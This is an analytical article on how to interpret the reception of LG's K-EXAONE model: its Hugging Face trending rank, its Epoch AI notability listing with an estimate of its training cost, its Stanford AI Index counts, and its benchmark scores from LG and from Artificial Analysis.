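Second place shows that K-EXAONE drew a burst of attention from Hugging Face users soon after its release. Most of the new models that trended on the site in 2025 came from China or were derived from Chinese models, so a Korean model near the top stood out. But models from outside large laboratories also make the list. By Hugging Face's count, individual users were the fourth most common source of new trending models that year.

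The rank is weak evidence of quality. Anyone can like K-EXAONE in a second, but running it requires a server with several expensive processors, so many of the people who liked it in the first week had probably not tried it. In the forum post *Trending*, a user who tested all eight trending Spaces one week reported that about six didn't work, despite having plenty of likes. This is one person's experience with apps, which can break for reasons unrelated to the model behind them, but it does show that people like things on Hugging Face that they haven't checked or that no longer work.

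Likes are also easy to fake. The description of Lesage's dataset calls the ranking a "vanity metric" and warns that some users may be tempted to create fake likes. There is no sign that LG did so, and it would not have needed to, since LG and its partners employ many people who could have given the model genuine likes.

The rank also doesn't show where the interest came from. LG called it international, but neither the trending list nor Lesage's dataset breaks likes down by country. The list combines likes from everywhere, so a few hundred Korean developers could have produced the same result as a few hundred developers spread over 50 countries. Hugging Face reports that people typically use models most in the region where they were developed, partly because those models represent their languages best. K-EXAONE was also national news in South Korea at the time. A large share of the likes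 therefore quite likely came from South Korea, though nobody outside Hugging Face can measure it.

A high rank at launch is weak evidence of lasting use. Interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release, and engagement lasts about six weeks on average, according to research by Choksi and colleagues that Hugging Face cites in its review. Hugging Face also cautions in the review that likes do not always reflect usage. Almost any well-publicized model would have its best trending rank in its first days, whether or not developers went on to build products with it.

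### Press coverage and independent comment

The press treated the rank as a bigger achievement with each retelling, although nothing new had happened. LG wrote of "strong international interest". The Korea Times wrote that the model was drawing strong interest "from AI researchers worldwide", although likes don't show whether the people who gave them are researchers. The cryptocurrency news site Cryptopolitan, in a story that the exchange MEXC reposted, wrote that the rank suggested "a strong interest from international leaders", but didn't name any.

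Most of the January coverage repeats LG's announcement. Asia Business Daily and Digital Today list the same achievements, including seventh place among open-weight models in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, and quote an LG executive on what they mean. Neither quotes anyone who had used the model. Cryptopolitan's story attributes the contest results to a statement by LG. These articles are good evidence of what LG wanted people to know about K-EXAONE, and they show that the announcement reached readers abroad, but they are not independent opinions of the model.

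The only reservation in The Korea Times' article came from LG's Jinsik Lee, who described the release as a starting point towards a frontier model. None of these articles includes criticism from outside LG.

The technology news site The Stack went a little further on 19 January, four days after the ministry announced its results. In *LG's MoE K-EXAONE dominates Korea's government AI talent search*, de Wet (2026) wrote that the model had scored "way above the competition" in common benchmarks and in government safety and security checks. The wording is the journalist's own. It compares K-EXAONE with the other Korean entrants and is based on test scores, not on experience of using the model, so it would be little help to an English-speaking developer choosing between K-EXAONE and a Chinese model.

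SemiAnalysis called South Korea "the clear leader in sovereign AI" months after the release, too late to count as a first reaction to K-EXAONE. This independent judgement covers the country's whole effort, including its chipmakers and four other teams.

Detailed comments from people who had tried the model in January are scarce. The number of comments would not be a good substitute, because some are automated. The Hugging Face page for K-EXAONE's technical report, for example, includes a comment by Librarian Bot, an automated account that recommends similar papers.

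The model's size is one likely reason for the scarcity. Hobbyists often publish the first informal tests of an open-weight model on forums such as r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run models on their own hardware. Even with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, K-EXAONE needs about 118 gigabytes of memory, while the largest consumer graphics cards have 32. LG did cover the cost of access through FriendliAI until 28 January, a little over two weeks after the announcement, so developers could use the model for free without owning a server.

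## Epoch AI's list of notable models

In January 2026 LG also announced that Epoch AI had added K-EXAONE to its list of notable AI models. The listing is easier to interpret than the trending rank because Epoch publishes its criteria. A model has to meet only one of them, and K-EXAONE probably qualified through its training cost. If so, the listing reflects the project's size more than the model's quality.

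Epoch AI, founded in 2021, collects data on AI models, chips and data centres. Its database of models goes back to 1950 and had 3,545 entries on 13 June 2026, according to *Inclusion*, the part of its documentation that sets out the criteria. *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, lists 1,128 of 3,731 models, or about 30 per cent, as meeting a notability criterion.

Epoch AI finds new models through a weekly automated search, press releases, news reports and its staff's reading. Anyone can also suggest a model by email. Epoch aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but less prominent ones can take months. K-EXAONE was on the list within 11 days.

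### The criteria

A model can enter the database at all only if reliable documents show that it exists, it learns from data, and someone has actually trained it. Epoch then marks it as notable if it meets any of these criteria, as documented in June 2026:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
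- more than one million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance
- an equivalent level of historical significance
- notability at least as great as the above, in the judgement of Epoch's staff

Epoch considers a model state of the art if there is good reason to believe it was the best in the world at some task of genuine interest when it came out. The usual evidence is a top score on a recognized benchmark. A benchmark is recognized if it has at least 100 citations, has at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or was published at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch sometimes accepts other evidence. For example, it counts the weather model GraphCast as state of the art because of a comparison on a weather database that is not a standalone benchmark.

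The last criterion gives Epoch's staff a lot of freedom. Their example is a model that doesn't have the highest score on an important task but offers the best performance for its cost.

These are the rules of June 2026, five months after K-EXAONE's listing, and it isn't clear whether they applied in January. Epoch AI's main database page, *Data on AI Models*, gave a looser summary both before and after the listing. In September 2025, it described the cost criterion as "over one million dollars", with no mention of 1 per cent. The page still had that wording in April 2026, when it also gave the citation threshold as 1,000, not 5,000. It also contains a second, shorter list of criteria that leaves out cost.

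Epoch AI's *Changelog*, whose last entry is dated 22 July 2025, lists no change to either threshold. Epoch may have changed the detailed rules without logging it, or it may have had the stricter rules all along and never updated the summary. The second explanation is quite possible, since the summary still listed 1,000 citations in October 2026, months after the documentation gave 5,000. Only the cost threshold matters for a model that was days old.

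### Which criterion K-EXAONE met

Epoch's database lists the criteria each notable model meets. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, meets four: historical significance, significant use, citations and training cost. No published account of K-EXAONE's listing seems to give the criteria it met. The Korea Times and Asia Business Daily reported only that the model was on the list.

K-EXAONE could not have qualified through citations, because LG announced the listing less than two weeks after the release, too soon for 1,000 citations, let alone 5,000. It almost certainly didn't have a million monthly users either, since it was new and few people have the hardware to run it.

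K-EXAONE is also unlikely to have qualified through state-of-the-art performance. The main chart in the *K-EXAONE Technical Report* compares the model with four other open-weight models on eight benchmarks. K-EXAONE comes first on only one, a safety test that LG built itself and that would hardly count as a recognized benchmark. On the chart's Korean-language test, it finished 0.3 points behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. Epoch might have accepted some narrower claim, but LG described the model's performance as comparable to that of open-weight models of similar size.

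Historical significance usually takes years to establish. Epoch looks for citations in later notable models or discussion in reviews and textbooks, and K-EXAONE was too new to have either.

That leaves training cost and the judgement of Epoch's staff. Cost is more likely, partly because the field for notability criteria has values for the other five criteria but none for staff judgement. A model the staff chose at their discretion would presumably have to be listed under one of those five, unless the guide to the field is incomplete.

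### What K-EXAONE cost to train

LG has not published a cost for K-EXAONE, but anyone can estimate one from the 1.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its technical report. That figure fits the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, which Epoch also uses in its notes on Llama 2. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, compute the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter. If each H100 carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the processor time is:

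1.52 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 1.06 million GPU-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $2.1 million.

Both assumptions are open to question. The speed is about 40 per cent of the H100's maximum for 16-bit arithmetic, which is typical of a well-run training job. But LG trained K-EXAONE with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process up to twice as fast. On the other hand, mixture-of-experts models often use processors less efficiently because the chips have to keep sending tokens to experts on other chips.

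The price of $2 an hour comes from Epoch AI's estimate that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or $1.99 an hour. One per cent of that cost is $4.9 million, more than twice the estimate for K-EXAONE.

| Operations per second per H100 | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour | Share of Grok 4's GPU-hours |
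|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.11 million | $3.2 million | $4.2 million | $6.3 million | 0.86% |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.06 million | $1.6 million | $2.1 million | $3.2 million | 0.43% |
| 8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.53 million | $0.8 million | $1.1 million | $1.6 million | 0.21% |

K-EXAONE therefore passes the $1 million test in every case except the one in which LG's processors were both very fast and very cheap. It fails the 1 per cent test in every case, even at the top row's $6.3 million, because at $3 an hour Grok 4 would also have cost more, about $740 million, and the threshold would have risen to $7.4 million. The hourly price affects both models' costs equally, so only the GPU-hours matter for this test.

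Epoch's figures for Llama 2-70B support the estimate. Epoch puts that model's training cost at $1,102,561 for about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. K-EXAONE took nearly twice as much computation, so at the same cost per operation it would also have cost about $2.1 million. Meta used Nvidia's older A100 processors, and newer chips generally do more work per dollar, so the true cost is more likely lower than higher.

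Epoch's method also counts processors that the state provided for free like any others, so the government's support doesn't affect the cost estimate. Epoch spreads the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life, counts the share used for the model and adds the cost of energy, regardless of what the developer paid.

LG's figure covers only pre-training, while Epoch's definition of training compute includes later stages such as reinforcement learning. LG hasn't published the computation for those stages, and including it could change the answer. To bring the total to 1 per cent of Grok 4's at the middle speed in the table, the later stages would have had to use about 1.3 times as much processor time as pre-training. That would be a lot for a team that was short of time and hardware.

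The threshold is uncertain too. Epoch based its Grok 4 estimate on what it knew about Grok 3, the previous model, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the most expensive training runs from Epoch's data and warns that the estimates "carry substantial uncertainty". If Grok 4 cost less than half of Epoch's estimate, K-EXAONE would pass even the stricter test. Epoch also gives a training cost for only 225 of its 3,731 models, so its staff must often judge this criterion without a published estimate.

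Epoch most likely included K-EXAONE under the simple $1 million rule, or something close to it. If not, its staff probably used their discretion, perhaps because the model was a flagship of a national programme.

If Epoch AI listed K-EXAONE because of its cost, the government's support made the listing almost automatic. At $2 per GPU-hour, a team running 1,024 H100s, the ministry's planned allocation for 2025, would use $1 million of processor time in about 20 days and pass the cost test regardless of the model's quality.

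### LG's five models and what a listing certifies

K-EXAONE was LG's fifth model on the list, after EXAONE 3.5, EXAONE Deep, EXAONE Path 2.0 and EXAONE 4.0. No other Korean company had as many. EXAONE Deep specializes in reasoning, and EXAONE Path 2.0 analyses pathology images (pictures of tissue samples). The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* reported the listing of both in July 2025 as a sign of South Korea's progress. EXAONE Path 2.0 may well have qualified for its performance on a medical task, so Epoch may not have listed all five for the same reason.

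LG has described inclusion on the list almost as an award. LG AI Research's *LG's EXAONE 3.5 listed in "Notable AI Models"* (2025) says that the listed models "have been rigorously evaluated" for performance, citations and other factors, and that researchers have judged them outstanding. Epoch's documentation doesn't support this. A model needs to meet only one of the criteria, so one that is expensive enough qualifies without any evaluation of its performance. Even for state-of-the-art models, Epoch can rely on published benchmark results. Epoch keeps its own benchmark data on frontier models in a separate database.

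Jie (2025), in *LG’s Exaone AI model matches DeepSeek in cost efficiency*, wrote that EXAONE 3.5 had received "high marks for cost efficiency" from Epoch. Epoch's notability criteria don't involve marks, and a model meets the cost criterion through high spending. Efficiency is only an example of what Epoch's staff may consider at their discretion.

LG's publicity may have contributed to the story about efficiency. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Also Spent 7 Billion on AI Development* reported what the head of LG AI Research had told a government meeting four days earlier, that the largest EXAONE 3.5 model cost 7 billion won, less than the reported training cost of DeepSeek's V3. At the article's exchange rate, that is about $4.8 million, more than double the estimate for K-EXAONE. K-EXAONE came out a year after EXAONE 3.5 and is seven times as large as that model.

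The difference has two plausible explanations. EXAONE 3.5 is a dense model, with 32 billion active parameters to K-EXAONE's 23 billion. LG may also have counted more than the final training run. Epoch AI points out that before that run, developers spend heavily on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. LG therefore probably spent well over $2.1 million on K-EXAONE in total.

K-EXAONE's listing means that Epoch found reliable evidence that LG trained the model, and that someone at Epoch judged it to meet at least one criterion for notability. Seventy per cent of the models in the database aren't marked as notable. Epoch also has no stake in the Korean competition, so its decision is more independent than LG's own announcements.

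The list is not a ranking, and the models on it vary enormously in training computation. K-EXAONE took about 0.3 per cent of the computation that Epoch estimates for Grok 4. Epoch separately labels models "frontier" if they were among the top five by training computation when they came out (the top ten, in older versions of the documentation). K-EXAONE almost certainly doesn't qualify, but its training used 15 times the 10²³ FLOP that Epoch requires for its "large-scale" label.

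A listing also doesn't indicate how open a model is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Developers most often offered such models through a paid or free online interface, with no weights to download.

### The count in Stanford's AI Index

The list matters more in South Korea than its modest criteria would suggest, because Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses it to count each country's notable models in its annual AI Index, and politicians and journalists treat the counts as a ranking of countries. The Korea Times described the list as a benchmark for the competitiveness of countries and companies.

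South Korea had no models in the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index Report and one, EXAONE 3.5, in the 2025 edition, which covered models released in 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Exaone 3.5, Stanford 'AI Index Report' Korea's Only AI Model* (2025) reports 40 models from the United States, 15 from China and 3 from France in the 2025 edition.

The 2026 edition, published on 13 April, credited South Korea with five models from 2025. That put it third, behind the United States with 50 and China with 30, and ahead of France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong, with one each. Four of the five Korean models came from LG AI Research, which had as many as DeepSeek and one more than Meta. This mainly shows that the count has little to do with influence or resources.

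Ten days later, the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that Stanford would raise the Korean figure to eight. The ministry had asked for another check of the models Korean companies launched in 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) lists all eight: four from LG (K-EXAONE, EXAONE 4.0, EXAONE Deep and EXAONE Path 2.0) and one each from Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and Naver Cloud.

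| AI Index edition | Models released in | South Korea | LG | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2024 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 15 |
| 2026, as published | 2025 | 5 | 4 | 50 | 30 |
| 2026, revision announced by the ministry | 2025 | 8 | 4 | – | – |

The revision left LG's count at four and added three models from its competitors in the sovereign AI project. Those three may have been missing from the original count because of timing. Stanford copied Epoch's data on 12 February, about six weeks after the five teams presented their models in Seoul, and Epoch warns that it can take months to add less prominent models. Stanford also cautions that the data is "not a census" and that Epoch keeps adding models from past years.

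South Korea's figure is the only one known to have changed because a government asked. If other countries' models were also missing in February and nobody asked Stanford to check again, the revised Korean figure isn't strictly comparable with theirs. Either way, eight models would leave South Korea in third place, far behind China.

The release date also helped, since a day's delay would have moved K-EXAONE into the next year's count. All five project teams' models arrived just in time for the 2026 edition because of the ministry's year-end deadline.

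Five of the eight South Korean models on the list came from the government's project, and the other three came from LG. When the ministry announced the revision, it said that the world was now recognizing "the performance of South Korean AI models", but the count is better evidence of investment than of performance.

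## Benchmark scores from LG and from Artificial Analysis

At release, K-EXAONE performed about as well as other open-weight models of its size and clearly worse than the best ones, both in LG's own tests and in independent tests by Artificial Analysis. LG ran many more tests, including several in Korean, but it chose the tests, settings and competing models itself. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tasks, but only in English.

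### How LG tested the model

In the *K-EXAONE Technical Report*, LG compares K-EXAONE with its predecessor, EXAONE 4.0, and with three foreign open-weight models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 (Qwen3). Qwen3 is the closest to K-EXAONE in size, with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. DeepSeek-V3.2 is nearly three times as large as K-EXAONE, and gpt-oss-120b is half as large, with only 5.1 billion active parameters.

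LG AI Research says it chose the foreign models because they were the best open-weight models in their class. It left out the Chinese model GLM-4.7, which led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index in January 2026. GLM-4.7 came out only in late December, probably too late for LG to include.

LG ran K-EXAONE at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and this top-p value limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 95 per cent. The model's answers therefore vary from run to run, and score differences of a point or less between models mean little.

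LG took some of the other models' scores from their makers' reports and blogs or from public leaderboards, and it marks these with an asterisk. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it used only published scores for the other models because each company's search system works differently. On two tests of software work, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, it used official results where they existed and ran the tests itself where they didn't. DeepSeek's high scores on both tests almost certainly come from DeepSeek itself.

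A score for software work depends on both the model and the program around it, which shows the model files, runs its commands and returns the results. For SWE-bench Verified, LG ran K-EXAONE in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple program of this kind. If DeepSeek used a more elaborate one, part of its lead came from the program.

### Strengths and weaknesses

The table shows ten of LG's results, all with the models' reasoning switched on. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

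| Benchmark | What it tests | K-EXAONE | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competition programming | 80.7 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 79.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.4 | 62.4 | 25.0 | 73.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 29.0 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 46.4 |
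| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions by experts | 13.6 | 14.9 | 18.2 | 25.1 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 53.5 | 50.7 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| KoBALT | Command of Korean | 61.8 | 54.3 | 56.1 | 62.7 |
| KMMLU-Pro | Korean professional knowledge | 67.3 | 62.4 | 71.6 | 72.1 |
| WildJailbreak | Resistance to harmful requests | 89.9 | 98.2 | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| KGC-Safety (LG's own) | Safety, with Korean topics | 96.1 | 92.5 | 66.2 | 73.0 |

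K-EXAONE's 92.8 on AIME 2025 is its most impressive-looking score but one of its least informative, because all four models scored within 0.8 points of each other. The AIME is an American competition for school students with 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points and the models differ by less than one problem.

The score seems genuine. K-EXAONE scored 92.2 on the 2026 AIME, according to LG AI Research's model card for K-EXAONE 2.0. That competition took place after K-EXAONE's release, so the model could not have memorized the answers from its training data, as it can with older competitions. LG ran both tests itself. On HMMT, another American competition, the score fell from 86.8 on the November 2025 problems to 80.7 on the February 2026 problems, possibly because the later ones were harder.

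The model was much weaker at software work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems from real software projects, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. K-EXAONE solved about half of them and DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly three-quarters. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, K-EXAONE trailed DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 17 points. It easily beat Qwen3 on both tests, but a developer with the hardware to run either K-EXAONE or DeepSeek-V3.2 would have had little reason to choose K-EXAONE as a coding assistant in January 2026.

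K-EXAONE scored lowest of the four models on Humanity's Last Exam, which mostly tests specialist knowledge. LG used only the questions without images and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini mark the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored nearly twice as high as K-EXAONE. It has more parameters and so can store more knowledge, but size doesn't explain why gpt-oss-120b, which is smaller than K-EXAONE, also scored slightly higher.

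DeepSeek-V3.2 beat K-EXAONE on four of LG's five Korean benchmarks and lost by 0.3 points on the fifth, a set of mathematics problems. The gap on KoBALT was 0.9 points in LG's results table but 0.3 in its main chart. On KMMLU-Pro, K-EXAONE also scored slightly below EXAONE 4.0's 67.7. Several LG researchers, including Jinsik Lee, helped create that benchmark, so LG deserves credit for publishing the result. K-EXAONE's advantage for a Korean company was that it came close to DeepSeek's model in Korean with about a third of the parameters.

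In the abstract, LG describes K-EXAONE as "comparable to open-weight models of similar size", but later in the report it makes the stronger claim that the model "often leads" across the tasks. K-EXAONE has the highest score in only two of the full table's 27 rows: KGC-Safety and the retail part of τ²-Bench, a test in which the model acts as a customer service agent.

The abstract is the better summary. K-EXAONE beat Qwen3 on 16 of the 26 rows where both have a score, and it also beat gpt-oss-120b on 16 of 26. Against DeepSeek-V3.2 it won 7 of 27. Without LG's two in-house benchmarks and BrowseComp, the simple averages over the remaining 24 rows are:

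| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 73.2 |
| K-EXAONE | 236 billion | 23 billion | 69.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 67.3 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 65.8 |

An average like this depends on which tests it includes. It counts τ²-Bench three times, for example, and K-EXAONE did far better than Qwen3 on that test. But the average shows that K-EXAONE's good position did not depend on LG's own benchmarks, and that OpenAI got almost the same results from a much smaller model.

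K-EXAONE compares less favourably when the models answer directly, without written reasoning. It then scored 44.6 on AIME 2025, against 70.3 for the corresponding version of Qwen3 and 56.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A user who turns reasoning off to save time therefore loses much more in mathematics with K-EXAONE than with its competitors. K-EXAONE still did well on AA-LCR, which tests finding and using information in long texts, scoring 45.2, about 13 points ahead of both.

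### KGC-Safety, LG's own safety test

LG designed KGC-Safety, the Korean Global Civic Safety Benchmark, because it considered existing safety tests too Western to cover the sensitivities of Korean society. It divided possible harms into 226 categories and wrote ten test cases for each, or 2,260 in total. The categories fall into four domains: universal human values, social safety, Korean sensitivity and future risk. About 40 per cent of the cases are plain questions. The rest are split equally among adversarial prompts, multi-turn conversations and questions in the model's various languages.

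In one example, a user says that people who came from North Korea aren't really citizens and asks how the law should treat them differently. An answer fails if it denies that these people are South Korean citizens with equal rights. Each category has five such criteria, and an answer that breaks any of them is unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini marks each answer safe or unsafe based on the question and the criteria. The score is the percentage of safe answers.

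K-EXAONE's score of 96.1 means the judge found about 88 of its answers unsafe, compared with about 170 for gpt-oss-120b and about 610 for DeepSeek-V3.2. K-EXAONE and gpt-oss-120b both scored 96.9 on social safety. K-EXAONE's largest lead was on Korean sensitivity, where it scored 94.3 to gpt-oss-120b's 86.3. Any bias the AI judge had toward models from its own company, OpenAI, would have helped gpt-oss-120b, so it can't explain K-EXAONE's lead.

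A more serious problem is that LG both built the model and wrote the criteria for judging it. The criteria for Korean sensitivity come from South Korea's constitution, statutes such as the National Security Act, and what LG calls verified historical consensus. A foreign model could fail a question for describing a territorial dispute neutrally, without being dangerous in any ordinary sense. LG also trained K-EXAONE for safety in the last stage of development, and it would have been natural to use the same list of harms. The score doesn't penalize needless refusals, so a model that refused every question would presumably do very well.

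K-EXAONE did worse on tests that LG didn't design. On WildJailbreak, which contains many kinds of harmful prompts, it scored eight points lower than gpt-oss-120b. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) is a set of 1,235 adversarial tasks about national security and public safety, including chemical weapons, terrorism and sensitive military information. The tasks are in English and Korean, with American and Korean settings. LG ran this test itself and published the results with K-EXAONE 2.0. K-EXAONE scored 60.9, while the Chinese models Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1 scored 86.1 and 73.2, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 47.6. K-EXAONE was evidently good at avoiding the kinds of answers that LG had listed, but not at resisting determined attempts to get dangerous information.

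LG has also published more than one figure for KGC-Safety. LG AI Research gave 96.2 in its English press release, while Asia Business Daily and Digital Today reported 97.83 as the average of the four domains. The four domain scores in the technical report average 95.9, so 97.83 is not just a different way of averaging them. The figures for the competing models are the same everywhere, apart from rounding. LG may have tested a different version of K-EXAONE or run the test again, but it hasn't explained the difference.

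### The government project's 13 benchmarks

LG also announced that K-EXAONE had averaged 72 points on the 13 benchmarks in the first round of the sovereign AI project, coming first on ten of them and posting the highest average of the five Korean models. The Korea Times attributed these figures to LG; they did not come from the ministry.

The average can't be compared with the average of the 24 rows in LG's technical report, because the tests are different. It also covers only five national teams, most of which had no more time or hardware than LG, so first place is a more modest achievement than it would be among open-weight models worldwide.

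The ministry's results of 15 January support LG's claim that K-EXAONE was the best of the five Korean models, but they don't confirm its average of 72. LG received 33.6 of 40 points for benchmarks and 31.6 of 35 from the experts, the highest score in both parts, and all 25 points for user feedback, according to AJP. Its total was 90.2 out of 100. An average of 72 per cent would convert to only 28.8 of the 40 benchmark points, so the ministry must have used other tests or another way of scoring.

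### Thirty-two points on the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis gives all models the same prompts on about ten benchmarks and combines the results into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Developers can't choose the tests or leave out a bad result, so the index is more useful than LG's own table for comparing companies. On 11 January 2026, LG announced that K-EXAONE had scored 32 on the index and ranked seventh in the world among open-weight models.

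That score almost certainly came from version 4.0 of the index, which Artificial Analysis had just introduced. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the new version as an average of ten benchmarks. Artificial Analysis had removed AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro because the best models had nearly mastered them. It replaced them with a test of office work, a test that penalizes wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance, and a set of unpublished physics problems. The change disadvantaged LG, because K-EXAONE had scored above 80 on all three of the removed tests.

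| Model | Index score, version 4.0 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 48 |
| GLM-4.7, the leading open-weight model | 42 |
| K-EXAONE | 32 |

K-EXAONE was ten points behind the best open-weight model and 19 behind the best model overall. Its score was 63 per cent of GPT-5.2's. Money Today (2026) reports that the sovereign AI project aims for 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, which would have meant a score of about 48 in January. Index points don't measure ability precisely, but the choice of tests can't explain a gap of that size.

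Some accounts of the ranking leave out the words "open-weight". Asia Business Daily wrote in its headline that K-EXAONE ranked seventh globally, and LG wrote the same in the sentence of its English press release that gives the score. The ranking excluded GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro because they are not open-weight.

It is less clear whether K-EXAONE was seventh among models or among developers. LG and the newspapers described a top ten of models, with six Chinese, three American and LG's own. But Artificial Analysis lists variants separately, including K-EXAONE with and without reasoning. A complete list would probably have included several versions from the same Chinese companies near the top, pushing K-EXAONE down. It seems more likely that the top ten included only each developer's best model, though LG's announcement doesn't make this clear.

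An earlier announcement supports both readings. Daum's *LG's AI model EXAONE 4.0 ranks 11th globally* reported in July 2025 that EXAONE 4.0 was fourth among open-weight models, behind one model each from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. That looks like a list with one entry per company. But the article gave LG's rank as a developer separately, so LG knew the difference and may have meant what it wrote in January. If the January ranking was of developers, only six other companies that release their weights ranked above LG, but more than six open-weight models may have been better than K-EXAONE.

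### Whether the outside tests confirm LG's figures

The index can also help check LG's own results, because several of its component tests appear in the technical report. Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, lists K-EXAONE's scores on what it describes as the individual evaluations behind the index. Opper doesn't name Artificial Analysis, so this is second-hand evidence, but the tests and the index name match.

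| Benchmark | LG's figure | Opper's figure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.8 | 84 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 79.1 | 78 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.6 | 14 |
| AIME 2025 | 92.8 | 90 |
| LiveCodeBench | 80.7 | 77 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 73.5 | 74 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 67.3 | 65 |
| Long-context reasoning | 53.5 | 61 |

In seven of the eight pairs, the two scores are within four points of each other. On long-context reasoning, the outside figure is higher than LG's. Small differences are normal, since testers use different prompts and sometimes different versions of a benchmark. If Opper's figures do come from Artificial Analysis, LG reported its results honestly, and a reader can trust the low scores in its table as well as the high ones.

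Both sets of tests showed that K-EXAONE in January 2026 was good at mathematics, short programming problems and following instructions, but weaker at long software tasks and questions that require rare knowledge. LG's table makes the model look closer to the leaders mainly because it includes easier tests, on which all good models score about the same, and because it compares K-EXAONE only with open-weight models.

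The index doesn't measure how well the model handles Korean, because Artificial Analysis tests in English. LG's results are still the main evidence of the model's Korean ability, supported by the Korean ministry's evaluation.

### Why the score later fell to 14

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave K-EXAONE 14 points, or 11 without reasoning. The score was lower than before because Artificial Analysis had changed the test. The model's weights were the same as in January.

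By October, the index was at version 4.3.2. It still had ten components, but Artificial Analysis had dropped GPQA Diamond, τ²-Bench Telecom and IFBench, the three on which K-EXAONE had done best. LG's figures for these are 79.1, 73.5 and 67.3. If all ten tests in version 4.0 counted equally, these three contributed this much to the total:

(79.1 + 73.5 + 67.3) ÷ 10 ≈ 22 points

That is more than two-thirds of K-EXAONE's 32. The replacements include more tests of office work and automation. Artificial Analysis also updated several of the remaining tests, for example moving from Terminal-Bench Hard to Terminal-Bench 4.0.

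Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index are not comparable, because the tests became much harder. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE* lists the nine components of version 4.1.1, in which τ³-Banking, a new customer service test about banking, had replaced τ²-Bench Telecom. When LG later ran the new test, K-EXAONE scored 14.2, compared with 73.5 on the old one. The much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 25.8 on the new test. EXAONE 4.0 had about 64 points on the index in July 2025, twice as many as K-EXAONE six months later, although K-EXAONE did better on 23 of the 24 tests for which LG published scores for both.

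Artificial Analysis also marks the score of 14 as an estimate and says that an independent evaluation is still to come. It hasn't explained how it arrived at the estimate. In August, it showed no index score for K-EXAONE and noted that the model had no public API, the online access testers normally use to send their questions. The estimate is good enough to show that K-EXAONE is now far from the top, but not to rank it against a model with 13 or 15 points.

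The leading models had also improved by August 2026, when the best scored between 61 and 63, according to Money Today. Kim (2026), in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*, reported 31 points for LG's entry, by then K-EXAONE 2.0. That was one point below the original model's January score, although LG found the new model better on most tests. By November, Artificial Analysis had labelled the original K-EXAONE "deprecated".

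Researchers can still test the model without an API because they can download the weights. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark published in November, ran K-EXAONE locally, along with SK Telecom's A.X K1 and Upstage's Solar Open. It tested the three Korean models on 287 new questions and on the 165 older benchmark questions they were based on. If a model does much worse on the new versions, its earlier scores may be partly due to familiarity with the originals. LG's own Korean results can't show this because LG used only existing questions.

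## Downloads, software support and use by developers

K-EXAONE had about 52,000 downloads on Hugging Face by mid-May 2026, a decent number for a model that few organizations have the hardware to run. Actual use is harder to document. The main programs for running language models soon supported K-EXAONE, though LG's engineers did much of the work of adding that support. After a free trial in January, the remaining hosting suited companies that could rent whole processors.

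### Downloads and likes

The figure of 52,000 downloads comes from PromptLayer, which describes them as downloads "since release". It may cover only the previous 30 days, because Hugging Face supplies that count to other programs by default. In that case, the total since release would be higher.

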